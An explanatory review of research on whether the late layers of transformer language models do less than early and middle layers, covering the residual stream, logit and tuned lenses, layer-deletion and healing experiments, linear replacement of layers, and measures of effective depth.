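# Do the late layers of transformers do less than the early and middle ones?

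## What the layers do, and what "limited functional complexity" can mean

Nearly all large language models are transformers, a kind of neural network. A transformer language model takes in text and gives a probability for every word that could come next. It computes these probabilities by passing the text through a stack of layers with the same structure. Many of the small models that researchers study for this purpose have 12 layers, while Llama 2 70B, one of the larger models whose weights Meta has released, has 80. Since about 2019, researchers have asked whether the layers near the end of the stack do less than the rest. Several groups have deleted late layers from a trained model and found that its scores on some tests barely changed. On other tests, the same deletions do harm from the first layer removed. Researchers disagree partly about the facts and partly because they test different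 claims under the same description.

"Early", "middle" and "late" refer to relative depth. In some studies the late layers are the second half of the network, and in others they are the last third, so two papers on "late layers" may cover different layers.

### From a token to a prediction

Software first splits the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. The model then looks up each token's vector, a list of numbers learned in training. The largest version of GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, vectors of 1,600 numbers, and 48 layers (nostalgebraist, 2020, *interpreting GPT*).

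Each layer changes these vectors only by adding to them. A token's vector is therefore the sum of its original embedding and the output of every layer so far. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running total the residual stream. The stream only carries information between layers and does no processing. A layer can use what another layer added many layers earlier, and information stays in the stream until some layer cancels it.

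A layer has two parts. The attention sublayer moves information between tokens. For each token, it computes weights over that token and the ones before it, takes a weighted sum of vectors derived from their streams, and adds the result (after one more matrix multiplication) to the token's own stream. Several attention heads do this in parallel. The feed-forward sublayer, or MLP, processes each token separately. In the standard design, it expands the token's vector to four times its width, applies a nonlinear function to each entry of the expanded vector (a neuron), and projects the result back down. Without the nonlinear function, the two matrices would combine into a single linear map.

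Most current models follow the pre-norm design, in which each sublayer receives a rescaled copy of the stream while the stream itself stays as it is. Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, write layer $l$ as

$$a_l = \mathrm{Attention}_l(\mathrm{Norm}(h_l)), \qquad \hat{h}_l = h_l + a_l$$

$$m_l = \mathrm{MLP}_l(\mathrm{Norm}(\hat{h}_l)), \qquad h_{l+1} = \hat{h}_l + m_l$$

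where $h_l$ is the stream on entry to the layer. The layer's contribution is $a_l + m_l$, which equals $h_{l+1} - h_l$. After the last of $L$ layers the model normalises the stream once more and multiplies it by an output matrix with one column per vocabulary entry. This gives a score, or logit, for every possible next token. The softmax function then exponentiates each score and divides by the sum, so that the scores become probabilities:

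$$y = \mathrm{softmax}(\mathrm{Norm}(h_L)\,W^{out})$$

Substituting each layer's equation into the next turns the final state into one long sum:

$$h_L = h_0 + \sum_{l=0}^{L-1} (a_l + m_l)$$

Gromov, Tirumala and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers*, start from this sum to explain why deleting layers might work. Losing a few terms would hardly matter if the terms were many and independent, but each layer computes its term from a stream that already contains all the earlier ones. Deleting layer 20 therefore gives layer 21 an input unlike those it had in training. Gromov and colleagues expect deletion to work where the stream changes slowly, because layer 21's new input then nearly equals its old one. They also expect early deletions to do more damage, since the error passes through every layer that follows. This makes deletion tests harder to interpret,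 because deleting a late layer disrupts fewer subsequent layers, whatever the deleted layer computes.

### Looking inside the stack

Ablating a component means switching it off or overwriting it to see how the model's output changes. The result depends on the substitute. A researcher can skip a layer, so that $h_{l+1} = h_l$, or replace its output with the average over many texts. Salfati (2026), in *Variance Is Not Importance*, tried both on the MLP in the last layer of Mistral 7B, an open model with 32 layers. Skipping the MLP raised perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, by 3.05, while using its average output raised it by 4.51.

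Activation patching replaces activations from one run with those from a second run on a contrasting text. Hatua (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of GPT-2*, swapped activations between sentences with and without a "not", one layer at a time, and measured how much the predicted sentiment changed. For simple negation, the last of GPT-2's 12 layers had the largest effect. However, the sentiment classifier was trained on that same final layer, so a patch there changed its input almost directly.

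Nostalgebraist's logit lens applies the output matrix directly to the stream after an intermediate layer, skipping the remaining layers. On GPT-2, the early layers gave nonsense or shallow guesses, the middle layers usually held a "pretty good guess", and the later ones refined it. There were exceptions, including a text that repeated a phrase involving the word "plasma". Copying the word was the obvious continuation, but "plasma" became the top prediction only in the very last layers.

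A layer may contain the relevant information even when the logit lens gives an implausible reading. In *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, Belrose, Furman and colleagues (2023) found that the logit lens failed to produce plausible predictions for the BLOOM and GPT-Neo models, and they warn that layers may encode the same feature differently. Salfati reports that about halfway up the stack in Mistral 7B, an untrained output head agreed with the full model's top word 5.5% of the time, compared with 30.2% for a head trained for that depth.

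A linear probe is a small classifier, essentially a weighted sum, that a researcher trains to predict some property of the text from the stream at a given layer while the model stays frozen. Hatua's classifier was a linear probe, and it identified sentiment with 95% accuracy. In *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline*, Tenney, Das and Pavlick (2019) used probing classifiers to find where a model stores grammatical information. They acknowledge that a probe can miss a pattern that is there, and that finding a pattern does not show how the model uses it.

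### Four claims under one phrase

In its weakest sense, "limited functional complexity" can mean that a late layer changes the stream little. The usual measures are the length of the layer's contribution relative to the stream, $\|a_l + m_l\| / \|h_l\|$, and the cosine similarity between the states before and after the layer. In *Attention Is All You Need But You Don't Need All Of It*, Tyukin, Dovonon and colleagues (2024) computed the cosine similarity for two Llama 2 models and found that successive states became more alike with depth, except at the last layer, which changed its input the most.

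A small change can still matter a lot. In layers 3 to 8 of GPT-2, 8 of the stream's 768 directions hold about 95% of its variance, but when Salfati kept only those 8, perplexity rose from 47 to 3,441. Keeping 256 directions, which hold about 99.9% of the variance, still gave a perplexity of 145. The model's predictions evidently depend heavily on directions in which the stream hardly varies.

A stronger claim is that the layer is removable, meaning that the model scores about as well without it. Whether this is true depends on the test, how many layers are removed at once, and whether any retraining follows. A layer that changes its input only slightly is not necessarily removable. Sajjad, Dalvi and colleagues (2020) found this in *On the Effect of Dropping Layers of Pre-trained Transformer Models* when they dropped the layers whose input and output were most similar. In BERT, which has 12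 layers, this rule picked layers 3 and 5 first, and the results were poor because removing lower layers hurt the model most. In XLNet, which also has 12 layers, the rule picked layers near the top and worked quite well.

Third, a late layer might do real work that is simple enough for a linear map to replace. Researchers measure this with $R^2$, the share of the variance in a layer's output that the best linear map predicts. Salfati reports that $R^2$ for whole layers of Mistral 7B rises from 0.17 at the first layer to 0.93 at the last. Replacing the last layer, which has 218 million parameters, with a linear map of 6.3 million raised perplexity by only 1.71 points. Because the map works on one token at a time, its success also implies that attention in that layer adds little that the token's own residual stream does not already predict. But replacing five layers in sequence raised perplexity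 by 151 points, because each replacement changes the inputs that the next map was fitted to, and the errors accumulate.

It is doubtful that a layer's linearity depends much on how late it comes. Whipp (2026), in *How Linear Is a Transformer Feed-Forward Block?*, solved for the best linear map of every MLP in three 12-layer models and found a different profile in each. In GPT-2 the third MLP scores 0.996 and the ninth 0.22. In Pythia-160m the scores rise over the second half to 0.99, while in llama-160m they are 0.90 or more at both ends and mostly between 0.37 and 0.59 elsewhere. Salfati reports about 0.95 for GPT-2 at every depth, but that figure measures a whole layer's contribution, whereas Whipp's measure the MLP alone. A few very large features can also inflate scores of this type, so neither set of results should be taken as the definitive linearity of GPT-2. *Half the Nonlinearity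 Is Wasted* (2026) found that single MLPs in the middle of the stack were nearly linear. It then replaced twelve MLPs with linear maps one after another, working outward from the centre and briefly fine-tuning the rest of the model after each replacement.

The last claim is that nothing builds on what a late layer writes: no later layer, and no later token. Csordás and colleagues test it by running a prompt twice, the second time with one layer skipped, and measuring how much the contribution of each later layer $l$ changes:

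$$\frac{\|(h_{l+1} - h_l) - (\bar{h}_{l+1} - \bar{h}_l)\|}{\|h_{l+1} - h_l\|}$$

The bars mark the run with the skipped layer. In a variant, they skip the layer only for the first part of the text and measure effects only on the tokens after it. In Llama 3.1 70B, on a few school mathematics problems, skipping a layer from the second half changed later layers' contributions little and later tokens hardly at all. The same layers still mattered about as much as early ones for predicting the current word, so a layer can be necessary even when later computation barely uses its output. The architecture explains some of this pattern, because later tokens can use a layer's output at an earlier token only through attention in a higher layer, and the last layer has no layer above it.

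An invented example shows the differences. A model is given the prompt "The review was not bad, so the chef felt", with two candidate words, "proud" and "upset". On entry to the last layer, the stream has a length of 20, and two of its coordinates serve directly as the words' scores: 2.3 for "upset" and 2.0 for "proud". (The example leaves out normalisation and all other words.) Softmax then gives "upset" 57%. The last layer adds 0.8 to the score for "proud" and subtracts 0.2 from the score for "upset", which raises "proud" to 67%. This contribution has a length of 0.82, or 4% of the stream, and no layer comes after it, but without it the model would pick the wrong word.

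Suppose also that the layer pushes towards "proud" when the stream marks both a negation and a harsh word, or neither, and towards "upset" when it marks only one. No linear map can reproduce this rule. If the four combinations are equally common and the pushes equally strong, the best linear fit is zero everywhere, with an $R^2$ of 0. The table compares this layer with two other invented ones.

| Invented layer | Changes the stream little | Removable | A linear map can replace it | Nothing builds on it |
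|---|---|---|---|---|
| The last layer, with its both-or-neither rule | yes | no | no | yes |
| A middle layer that uses a fixed matrix to copy the two marks, faintly, to where the last layer picks them up | yes | no | yes | no |
| A late layer that always adds the same long vector, in a direction that no other part of the model uses | no | yes | yes | yes |

### Where the question came from

The question first arose with BERT, a transformer that Google trained to fill in missing words. In its 24-layer version, Tenney and colleagues found that information about parts of speech appeared earliest, followed by sentence structure, who did what to whom, and finally coreference (which expressions refer to the same thing). This order suggests that the late layers handle the most abstract information. But they also found that, for many tasks, the probes could classify most examples correctly within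 the first seven layers, which they attributed to shallow cues that are enough for the easy examples.

A year later Sajjad and colleagues removed layers from BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet, then fine-tuned the smaller models on a set of language-understanding tasks. Their method worked on ordinary models that had already been trained, whereas the earlier LayerDrop method trains a model from the start to tolerate missing layers. Removing the top six of 12 layers lowered the average score by 2.91 points for BERT and 1.81 for XLNet, and removing layers from the bottom did the most harm. They had suspected that the top layers were less needed because earlier work found them specialised for the original training task. That reasoning applies to a classifier, which no longer has to guess missing words, but not to a model that writes text, which still has to predict the next word, as it did in training.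 The same year, the logit lens was used to examine the question in text-generating models, and Gromov and colleagues later tested layer deletion on such models with up to 70 billion parameters.

There are three competing views of late layers. The first is that they mostly refine a prediction that earlier layers have already formed, and that many of them can be removed with little loss in performance. The second is that they do work of their own, which is evident in reasoning and generated text, and that the layers a model can do without are in the middle. The third is that late layers are weak in many current models because of how they were trained, which makes the residual stream grow with depth until each new layer barely changes its direction.

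## The case from removal

The view that late layers are dispensable rests mainly on deletion experiments. If a shortened model keeps its score on a test, the deleted layers were not necessary for that test. Gromov and colleagues ran such experiments on seven open models from 2023: three sizes of Llama 2, two of Qwen, Mistral 7B and Microsoft's small Phi-2. The models have 2.7 to 70 billion parameters and 32 to 80 layers.

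### Deleting a block and healing the join

The method deletes a block of $n$ consecutive layers. To choose the block, Gromov and colleagues compare the residual stream on entry to layer $l$ with the stream $n$ layers later, and measure the angle between the two:

$$d(h_l, h_{l+n}) = \frac{1}{\pi}\arccos\left(\frac{h_l \cdot h_{l+n}}{\|h_l\|\,\|h_{l+n}\|}\right)$$

The fraction in brackets is the cosine similarity. The distance is 0 for two vectors that point the same way, 0.5 for vectors at right angles and 1 for opposite vectors. A cosine of 0.99 corresponds to an angle of about 8 degrees and a distance of about 0.045. They measure only the last token of each text, because only its vector depends on the whole text. When comparing the seven models, they averaged the distance over 10,000 samples from C4, a large collection of web pages.

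They compute this distance for every possible starting layer and delete the block with the smallest distance. The stream that entered the block then goes straight into the first layer after it. Because the measure ignores length, a block that doubled the stream without turning it would have a distance of zero. Deleting such a block would still have an effect, because later layers would add their contributions to a stream half as long, and each contribution would turn it further.

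The last, optional step is healing, a short fine-tuning on C4 that repairs the mismatch at the join. Gromov and colleagues stored the model's weights at four-bit precision, froze them, and trained only small matrices added to the MLPs. Training ran for 5,000 steps of 16 texts each. The texts were 2,048 tokens long for the smaller models and 4,096 for the larger ones, for a total of 164 million and 328 million tokens respectively. Meta trained Llama 2 on about 2 trillion tokens, so healing adds less than 0.02% to its training text. The model seems unlikely to relearn much lost knowledge from so little.

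The main test was MMLU, a set of four-option multiple-choice questions on many academic and professional subjects, where guessing scores 25%. As Gromov and colleagues removed more layers, accuracy at first stayed close to that of the full model and then fell abruptly to chance. The fall came when about 45–55% of layers had been removed from the Llama 2 models, 35% from Mistral 7B, 25% from Phi-2 and 20% from the Qwen models. Llama 2 70B could therefore lose 40% of its layers, or 32 layers, before the fall. Accuracy on BoolQ, a test of yes-or-no questions about a passage, followed the same pattern, although healing made more difference there.

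For three of the seven models, Gromov and colleagues chose the size of the added matrices that gave the best MMLU accuracy, which inflates the healed scores. But healing improved MMLU only modestly and moved the collapse only slightly, so the main result does not depend on this choice.

To check whether MMLU scores would survive the loss of any layers, Gromov and colleagues removed random layers from Llama 2 7B in one series of tests and shallow layers in another. Scores in both series were clearly worse than when they removed the blocks chosen by angle. The position of the deleted layers therefore matters, although part of the difference may come from the wider disruption that early deletions cause.

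### Cutting from the end, and why the last layer stays

In most of the seven models, the angles were smallest between deep layers, but blocks that included the last layer had angles at or near the maximum. This suggested a simpler rule that requires no measurement: keep the last layer and delete backwards from the one before it. For example, removing 20 layers from an 80-layer model means deleting layers 60 to 79 and connecting layer 59 to layer 80.

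Without healing, the simple rule did badly on Llama 2 70B: accuracy fell quickly towards chance, and text prediction suffered after even small cuts. With healing, the rule nearly matched the angle-based method. Gromov and colleagues conclude that healing repairs the join between the remaining layers and does not teach the model new knowledge. Under this rule, then, the late layers are dispensable only if some retraining follows.

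The last layer is different because it prepares the stream for the output matrix. In *ShortGPT*, Men, Xu and colleagues (2024) tested the last layer of Llama 2 7B by deleting its attention, its MLP, or both. The full model had a perplexity of 7.60 on a sample of books. Deleting only the attention raised this to 7.65, deleting only the MLP raised it to 12.35, and deleting the whole layer raised it to 13.37. They suggest that the final MLP is effectively part of the classifier that picks the next token. Gromov and colleagues suspect a link with the tuned lens, which needs a trained translation step to read predictions from intermediate layers.

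### Scoring layers one at a time

Men and colleagues reached a similar conclusion independently and at about the same time. Their score for a layer, which they call block influence, is

$$\mathrm{BI}_l = 1 - \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{h_l \cdot h_{l+1}}{\|h_l\|\,\|h_{l+1}\|}\right]$$

where the average runs over texts and over all tokens in them. This is the same comparison as before, using the cosine itself instead of the angle, but it rates each layer separately. They rank the layers by this score and delete the lowest, so the deleted layers need not be neighbours.

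Deleting a single middle or later layer from Llama 2 7B or from Baichuan2 7B, a model trained largely on Chinese, usually made little difference. Deleting one of the first layers or the last layer mattered more. The first layers are also important in larger and newer models. *Post-LayerNorm Is Back* (2026) reports that deleting one of the first layers from Qwen2.5 72B or Llama 3.3 70B, which have 80 layers each, sent perplexity above 10,000.

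Men and colleagues removed about a quarter of the parameters from four models and ran 13 tests on them without retraining. The pruned models kept between 85% and 92% of their original average scores. Llama 2 13B lost 10 of its 40 layers, and its MMLU score fell from 55.0% to either 52.2% or 54.7% (the paper gives both figures). Llama 2 7B's MMLU score fell from 45.4% to 44.0%.

These averages understate the loss, since a model that guesses still scores points. On HellaSwag, where the model picks the most likely continuation of a short passage from four options, Llama 2 7B's score fell from 71.3% to 53.0%. That is 74% of the original score but only 61% of the margin above chance. The average also includes tests on which even the full model scored no better than chance. On CMNLI, a Chinese inference test with three possible answers, the full and pruned models both scored 33%.

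Removing layers did more damage on tests that were not multiple-choice. On XSum, which asks for a one-sentence summary of a news article, the pruned Llama 2 7B fell from 19.4 to 0.7, although the 13B model fell only from 23.5 to 17.6. Text prediction also got worse, even when the MMLU score barely changed. In a version of Llama 2 7B with its weights stored at lower precision, removing 9 of 32 layers raised perplexity from 8.0 to 40.8, while the MMLU score went from 43.2% to 43.4%.

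### Unused depth, or knowledge stored early

Gromov and colleagues offer two explanations for their results. One is that current training methods do not properly use the parameters in the deeper layers. The other is that the shallow layers are critical to storing knowledge, so the deeper ones could be doing work that MMLU does not test. The explanations are compatible, but they predict different effects from removing the deeper layers. If those layers are simply unused, removing them should not lower scores much on any test.

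On held-out web text, however, the loss (the logarithm of perplexity) of the healed models rose slowly and steadily as more layers were removed, with no jump where MMLU scores collapsed. The deleted layers were therefore contributing to prediction even in the range where MMLU scores hardly changed. The steady rise also suggests that the abrupt fall in MMLU scores is partly due to how the test is scored. A multiple-choice score changes only when a wrong option overtakes the right one, so a model can deteriorate for some time before its score falls.

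They also tested Llama 2 70B on HellaSwag and on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems. Both scores fell with any amount of pruning. HellaSwag is a multiple-choice test like MMLU, so the format alone cannot explain why MMLU scores are so robust to pruning.

Another possibility was that pruned models fail whenever they have to write at length, because small errors accumulate. To test this, Gromov and colleagues had the model write out its reasoning before answering MMLU questions. Accuracy again stayed level over a range of deletions, though it started from about 43% instead of 69%. They take this as initial evidence that the deeper layers help with reasoning and matter less for recalling knowledge. Later work on newer models supports this for mathematics and code. In *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning*, Shrestha, Shrestha and colleagues (2026) found that healing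 restored classification scores far better than scores on generative tasks.

### Replacing layers with a linear map

A model that still works after losing a layer does not show that the layer's function was simple. A more direct test is to put something simple in its place. Razzhigaev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues (2024), in *Your Transformer is Secretly Linear*, first measured how well a linear map predicts the stream after a layer from the stream before it. They collect the states of many tokens in two matrices, $X$ before the layer and $Y$ after it, subtract the averages, and compute

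$$1 - \min_A \left\| \frac{X}{\|X\|}A - \frac{Y}{\|Y\|} \right\|^2$$

where $A$ can be any linear map. A score of 1 means that some linear map predicts the new states perfectly. Layers in the GPT, Llama, OPT and BLOOM families scored close to 1, and the paper's headline figure is 0.99.

Most of this score comes from the residual path. The new state is the old state plus the layer's contribution, $Y = X + F$, so a map that merely copies $X$ already gets most of $Y$ right. If $A$ only rescales $X$ by $\|X\|/\|Y\|$, the error that remains is $\|F\|^2/\|Y\|^2$, and the best map can only do better. The score is therefore at least

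$$1 - \frac{\|F\|^2}{\|Y\|^2}$$

If a layer's contribution is a tenth as long as the stream, the score is at least 0.99, whatever the layer computes. The invented last layer that chose between "proud" and "upset" added a vector about 4% as long as the stream. No linear map can reproduce that layer's rule, but it would score above 0.998 if the proportion were the same after subtracting the averages.

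Razzhigaev and colleagues make the same point about their own result. When they subtracted each layer's input and scored only what the layer added, linearity dropped considerably. They also note that these additions are small compared with the residual stream. A score near 0.99 therefore mostly reflects the similarity between successive states.

Their training experiments also suggest that layers may do complex processing even when successive states are similar. They trained small models with a penalty that pulled successive states closer together. The layers' contributions became less linear, and the average score of a model with 650 million parameters on a set of language-understanding tests rose from 43.3 to 46.1. They hypothesize that the model compensates for smaller changes with more non-linear processing.

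Replacement is more informative than the score. Razzhigaev and colleagues removed the most linear layers of OPT 1.3B one after another. A few deletions did little harm, and the damage was smaller when they put linear maps in the gaps and trained the maps to imitate the missing layers. Shopkhoev, Ali and colleagues (2025), in *ReplaceMe*, extended the idea to whole blocks in larger models, without any training by gradient descent in the simplest version. They choose a block by cosine distance, much as Gromov and colleagues do. If the block consists of the $n$ layers after layer $i$, they look for the matrix $T$ that minimises

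$$\| \hat{h}_i + m_i T - h_{i+n+1} \|^2$$

summed over the tokens of a small sample of text. Here $m_i$ is the output of the last MLP before the gap, $\hat{h}_i$ is the stream just before the model adds that output, and $h_{i+n+1}$ is the stream after the deleted block. Plain deletion is the special case in which $T$ changes nothing. Because an MLP ends in a matrix multiplication, $T$ can be merged into that matrix, and the repaired model is no larger than the pruned one.

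A version of this method that minimises the cosine distance removed a quarter of Llama 2 7B and kept 92.5% of the model's average score on ten tests. The MMLU score fell from 46.8% to 46.4%, and the HellaSwag score from 71.3% to 59.4%. The method of Gromov and colleagues kept 90.3% of the average after healing.

The clearest evidence comes from Llama 3 8B, where Shopkhoev and colleagues again removed a quarter of the model and compared the linear map with plain deletion. Average accuracy on six multiple-choice tests was 70% for the full model, 58% after plain deletion and 63% with the map. Perplexity on a text-prediction test rose from 3.1 for the full model to 2,217 after plain deletion, but only to 15.9 with the map.

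A single linear map thus repairs most of the damage from deletion without moving any information between tokens. But perplexity is still five times that of the original, which is a large loss, so the deleted block was doing something the map could not reproduce. The method also works less well as more layers are removed. Average accuracy on the same six tests was 64.6% with an eighth of the layers gone, 60.7% with a quarter, 51% with three eighths and 38.6% with half. Cuts as large as the last two need retraining, according to the paper.

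One map for a whole block also avoids the errors that build up across Salfati's five separate maps, because it is the only approximation and the original layers follow it.

### Newer models

Su, Xiang and colleagues (2026) repeated the MMLU result on recent models in *Repair Changes Which Layers to Remove*. They pruned Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3.1 models, as well as Qwen3.8 27B, a newer design in which most layers use a form of attention that needs less compute. They used the same kind of linear repair for every selection method. When they removed the quarter of layers ranked least important by block influence, Llama 3.1 8B still scored 67.1% on MMLU and Qwen3 14B scored 68.4%. The removed layers were deep ones, as in the older models.

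The same rule did much worse on other multiple-choice tests. The table gives average accuracy on five tests of common sense and school science, where guessing would score about 35%. For the last column, Su and colleagues used training questions from those same five tests to search for the layers to remove.

| Model | Layers removed | Full model | Lowest block influence removed | Layers chosen by search on the tests' training questions |
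|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | 7 of 28 | 60.0% | 46.1% | 47.1% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 8 of 34 | 69.8% | 50.8% | 59.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8 of 32 | 72.4% | 59.5% | 61.2% |
| Qwen3 14B | 10 of 40 | 73.0% | 49.2% | 59.5% |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 16 of 64 | 72.8% | 40.6% | 66.8% |

Some layers of Qwen3.8 27B are evidently dispensable, since the search removed a quarter of the model's layers and kept 92% of the score. But similarity between states is a poor way to find them in this model. The cosine rule from *ReplaceMe* selected the first layers of the stack, and removing them reduced accuracy to 42.2%.

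The rule is unreliable in the other models too. Su and colleagues compared the cosine distances of equal-length blocks with the loss after removing each block and repairing the model. The rank correlation, which would be 1 if the rule ordered the blocks perfectly, ranged from −0.21 to 0.36 across models. These results weaken the argument that a layer must be unimportant because it barely changes the direction of the residual stream, but they don't contradict the finding that MMLU scores hold up when deep layers are removed.

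Whether the removed layers are consecutive also matters. Su and colleagues grouped the layers of four models in pairs and tested the removal of every combination of up to six pairs (four in Qwen3 14B), about 53,000 pruned models in total. When they removed four or more pairs without repair, the best combination always consisted of two or three separate runs, and the best single block had a perplexity between 18% and 588% higher. This contradicts, for larger cuts without repair, Gromov and colleagues' expectation that a single block would be safest because every separate gap creates its own mismatch. With linear repair, a single block was often the best choice or close to it.

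Removing two nearby layers together usually harms the model more than the two separate deletions added together. This extra harm shrinks as the layers get farther apart and is close to zero beyond a distance of about ten layers. It persisted when Su and colleagues replaced a deleted layer with its average contribution, so they attribute it to lost computation. Neighbouring layers may do overlapping work, so that the model can lose either one but not both. If so, deleting layers one at a time understates how much the model depends on them as a group.

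Which layers are dispensable depends on the measure used to select them. When Su and colleagues chose layers by their effect on perplexity, the search removed middle layers from Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 14B, and MMLU fell to between 24% and 28%, about chance. When they chose by MMLU accuracy, the search removed deep layers instead. Qwen3 14B then scored 53.3% with 15 of its 40 layers removed, while no other selection method left it above 26.7%.

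In *Rethinking Layer Redundancy*, Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026) found a similar dependence in Llama 3, Llama 3.1 and Qwen3 models with about 8 billion parameters. They compared seven search methods and two selection criteria, without healing. Selecting by perplexity removed mostly neighbouring layers from the middle to the late part of the stack, whereas selecting by success on common-sense questions spread the deletions more widely. The two criteria can also produce very different models. Seven deletions chosen by the question criterion lowered Qwen3 8B's average on six tests from 74.1% to 61.0%, but raised its perplexity on Wikipedia text from 9.7 to 541.

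## The case from measurement: late layers refine a prediction already formed

Deletion experiments show whether a model can do without a layer, but they reveal little about what the layer normally does. Csordás and colleagues measured what each layer adds in an intact model, then skipped layers one at a time and tracked the effects.

Csordás and colleagues first found that, among 132 base models on a public leaderboard, those with more layers scored higher, even after allowing for the width of the residual stream and of the MLPs. Extra layers might let a model build complex results out of simpler ones, or they might only divide the same work into smaller steps. To find out which, they mainly studied Llama 3.1 70B, which has 80 layers, on 10 random math problems from GSM8K. Pruning hurts performance on math more than on most tasks, so if late layers build on earlier results in any task, they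 should do so in math.

### Smaller contributions that reinforce the stream

In Llama 3.1 70B, the length of each layer's contribution relative to the residual stream stays fairly even through the first half of the model, drops sharply near the middle, and recovers only in the last few layers. The drop is steepest for attention. The residual stream grows with depth, so a late layer would need to make a longer contribution to keep the same ratio.

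The direction of the contributions changes at about the same depth. Csordás and colleagues computed the cosine similarity between each layer's contribution, $a_l + m_l$, and the stream it is added to, $h_l$. The similarity between successive states is less useful for distinguishing layers because it is close to 1 at almost every layer. They interpret a value near zero as adding a new feature, a negative value as erasing something already in the stream, and a positive value as reinforcing it. The similarity is near zero at the first layer and mostly positive for a stretch after it. It is then largely negative for the rest of the first half, and switches abruptly to positive near the middle.

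The sign of the cosine describes the kind of change more than its size. If a layer's contribution is a fifth as long as the stream, it turns the stream by about 10 degrees when the cosine is 0.3 and by about 11 degrees when it is −0.3. Csordás and colleagues acknowledge that if a layer writes a new feature while strengthening an old one, only the strengthening shows up in the cosine. A positive value in the second half of the network therefore doesn't prove that nothing new is being added.

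### What later layers and later tokens use

The skipping experiments test this more directly. When Csordás and colleagues skipped a late layer, the layers above it changed little, even for the token and prompt with the largest change. They chose the maximum because a late layer might matter only rarely, when a problem needs a deep computation.

Since the late layers still matter for the current prediction, Csordás and colleagues conclude that they do important work, but mostly independently of each other. This claim is narrower than saying late layers are redundant. If twenty layers each make a small, independent correction to the same prediction, removing all twenty could still change the answer.

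Skipping a late layer, other than some at the very top, had almost no effect on later tokens, so Csordás and colleagues infer that late layers do not compute partial results for later tokens to reuse. However, these experiments kept the text fixed, so they leave out one way late layers can affect later tokens. When a model writes, the word it picks becomes part of its input, so a late layer that changes the word also changes what follows.

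Logit lens results for the second half are similar. In Llama 3.1 70B, the lens's predictions start to approach the model's final ones at about the depth where the contributions shrink. Csordás and colleagues compared these predictions using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another, and the overlap between their five most likely tokens.

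They also looked for pairs of layers that work together by subtracting one layer's contribution from the input of each later layer separately, without letting the change spread. A few pairs stood out, including some whose layers were far apart. These pairs might be parts of mechanisms that span several layers and tokens, such as induction heads, which continue a pattern that occurred earlier in the text.

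Llama 3.1 8B and 405B behaved much like the 70B model. So did the instruction-tuned 70B model, although its late layers had slightly more effect on future tokens. The early and late halves differed less in Qwen3 8B and 14B. In Qwen3 32B, by contrast, the early layers were less important than the late ones. The early layers worked largely independently, and the model began combining information across tokens only around layer 40, where a single layer gathered most of what earlier layers had written. A sharp division at the middle of the stack is therefore not a general property of transformers, or even of pre-norm transformers.

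### Early guesses and late choices

If late layers refine a prediction, earlier layers must already have formed one. In *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2026) used the tuned lens to track predictions from layer to layer in GPT-2 XL, Pythia 6.9B, Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B.

On Wikipedia text, the ten most frequent tokens in the vocabulary made up more than 75% of top predictions at the first layer of Pythia 6.9B, compared with about a third at the last. About 80% of these early predictions had changed by the last layer. When the first layer's top prediction was a token outside the thousand most common, it almost always changed.

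The early "guesses" might come from the lens itself, since a lens trained to imitate the final prediction would fall back on common words wherever it found little other information in the residual stream. To check, Gupta and colleagues trained their own lens and cut the number of updates for the most frequent token by a factor of 1,000. That token still dominated the early predictions. They attribute the pattern to how little context the early layers hold. Either way, the refinement view has to rest on what the middle layers produce, because a first guess that usually turns out wrong can hardly count as a prediction already formed.

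Multiple-choice questions show what the middle layers contribute. The valid answers (such as the letters A to D) rose to the top of the ranking within the first half of the stack, but their order settled only in the second half, and on MMLU the top choice in Pythia 6.9B kept switching. To confirm this without a lens, Gupta and colleagues took the vector at the answer position of a sentiment question and patched it into an MMLU question at the same layer. The model still answered with a letter after an early patch, but answered "positive" or "negative" after a patch beyond the transition.

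Here, "refining" means choosing the answer, since a model that has only narrowed the options to four letters would score no better than chance. The lens shows when the full model's eventual choice becomes readable, but a shortened model might reach the same choice in fewer layers, so this doesn't necessarily conflict with Gromov and colleagues' finding that Llama 2 models keep their MMLU scores after losing many deep layers.

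The depth at which a prediction appears also depends on the word. In Pythia 6.9B and Llama 3 8B, which have 32 layers each, determiners such as "the" first reached the top of the ranking at around layer 5 on average, while nouns, verbs and adjectives did so nearer layer 20. When Pythia recalled facts whose answers were three tokens long, like "New York City", the first token appeared around layer 27, the second around layer 20 and the third around layer 12. Once the model has written "New York", it needs little computation to add "City". An average over all the tokens in a text mixes these cases, and most text contains many easy tokens.

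### The same computation in more steps

A deeper model could still use its additional layers for computations that a shallower model doesn't perform. Csordás and colleagues tested this with two independently trained models, Qwen2.5 1.5B with 28 layers and Qwen2.5 14B with 48. For each of the 1,344 pairs of layers, one from each model, they trained a linear map to predict the larger model's residual stream from the smaller one's, and measured the error relative to the length of the target vector.

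The best matches were between layers at the same relative depth. For example, a layer halfway up the small model best predicted the layer halfway up the large one. If the large model had used its upper layers for new kinds of computation, no layer of the small model should have predicted them well. Csordás and colleagues conclude that the large model more likely spreads the same kind of computation over more layers.

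This experiment is stronger evidence that the models process information in a similar order than that they compute the same things. Even the best available match can leave an error, and that error would contain anything the large model does differently. The experiment also covers only one pair of models, because training the maps took 80 GPU-days. *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar* (2026) reaches a compatible conclusion from the hidden states of language models, that most layers do not build increasingly abstract features from those in earlier layers.

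### Three values for effective depth

Hu, Zhou and Zhang (2025), in *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?*, turned these patterns into numbers. Effective depth is the depth at which a model appears to stop building new features and start refining its prediction. Hu and colleagues locate it in three ways:

- the layer where the average cosine between contributions and stream changes from negative to positive;
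- the layer where the KL divergence between the logit lens and the final prediction falls below half its maximum;
- the layer where the overlap between the two lists of five most likely tokens first exceeds 0.3.

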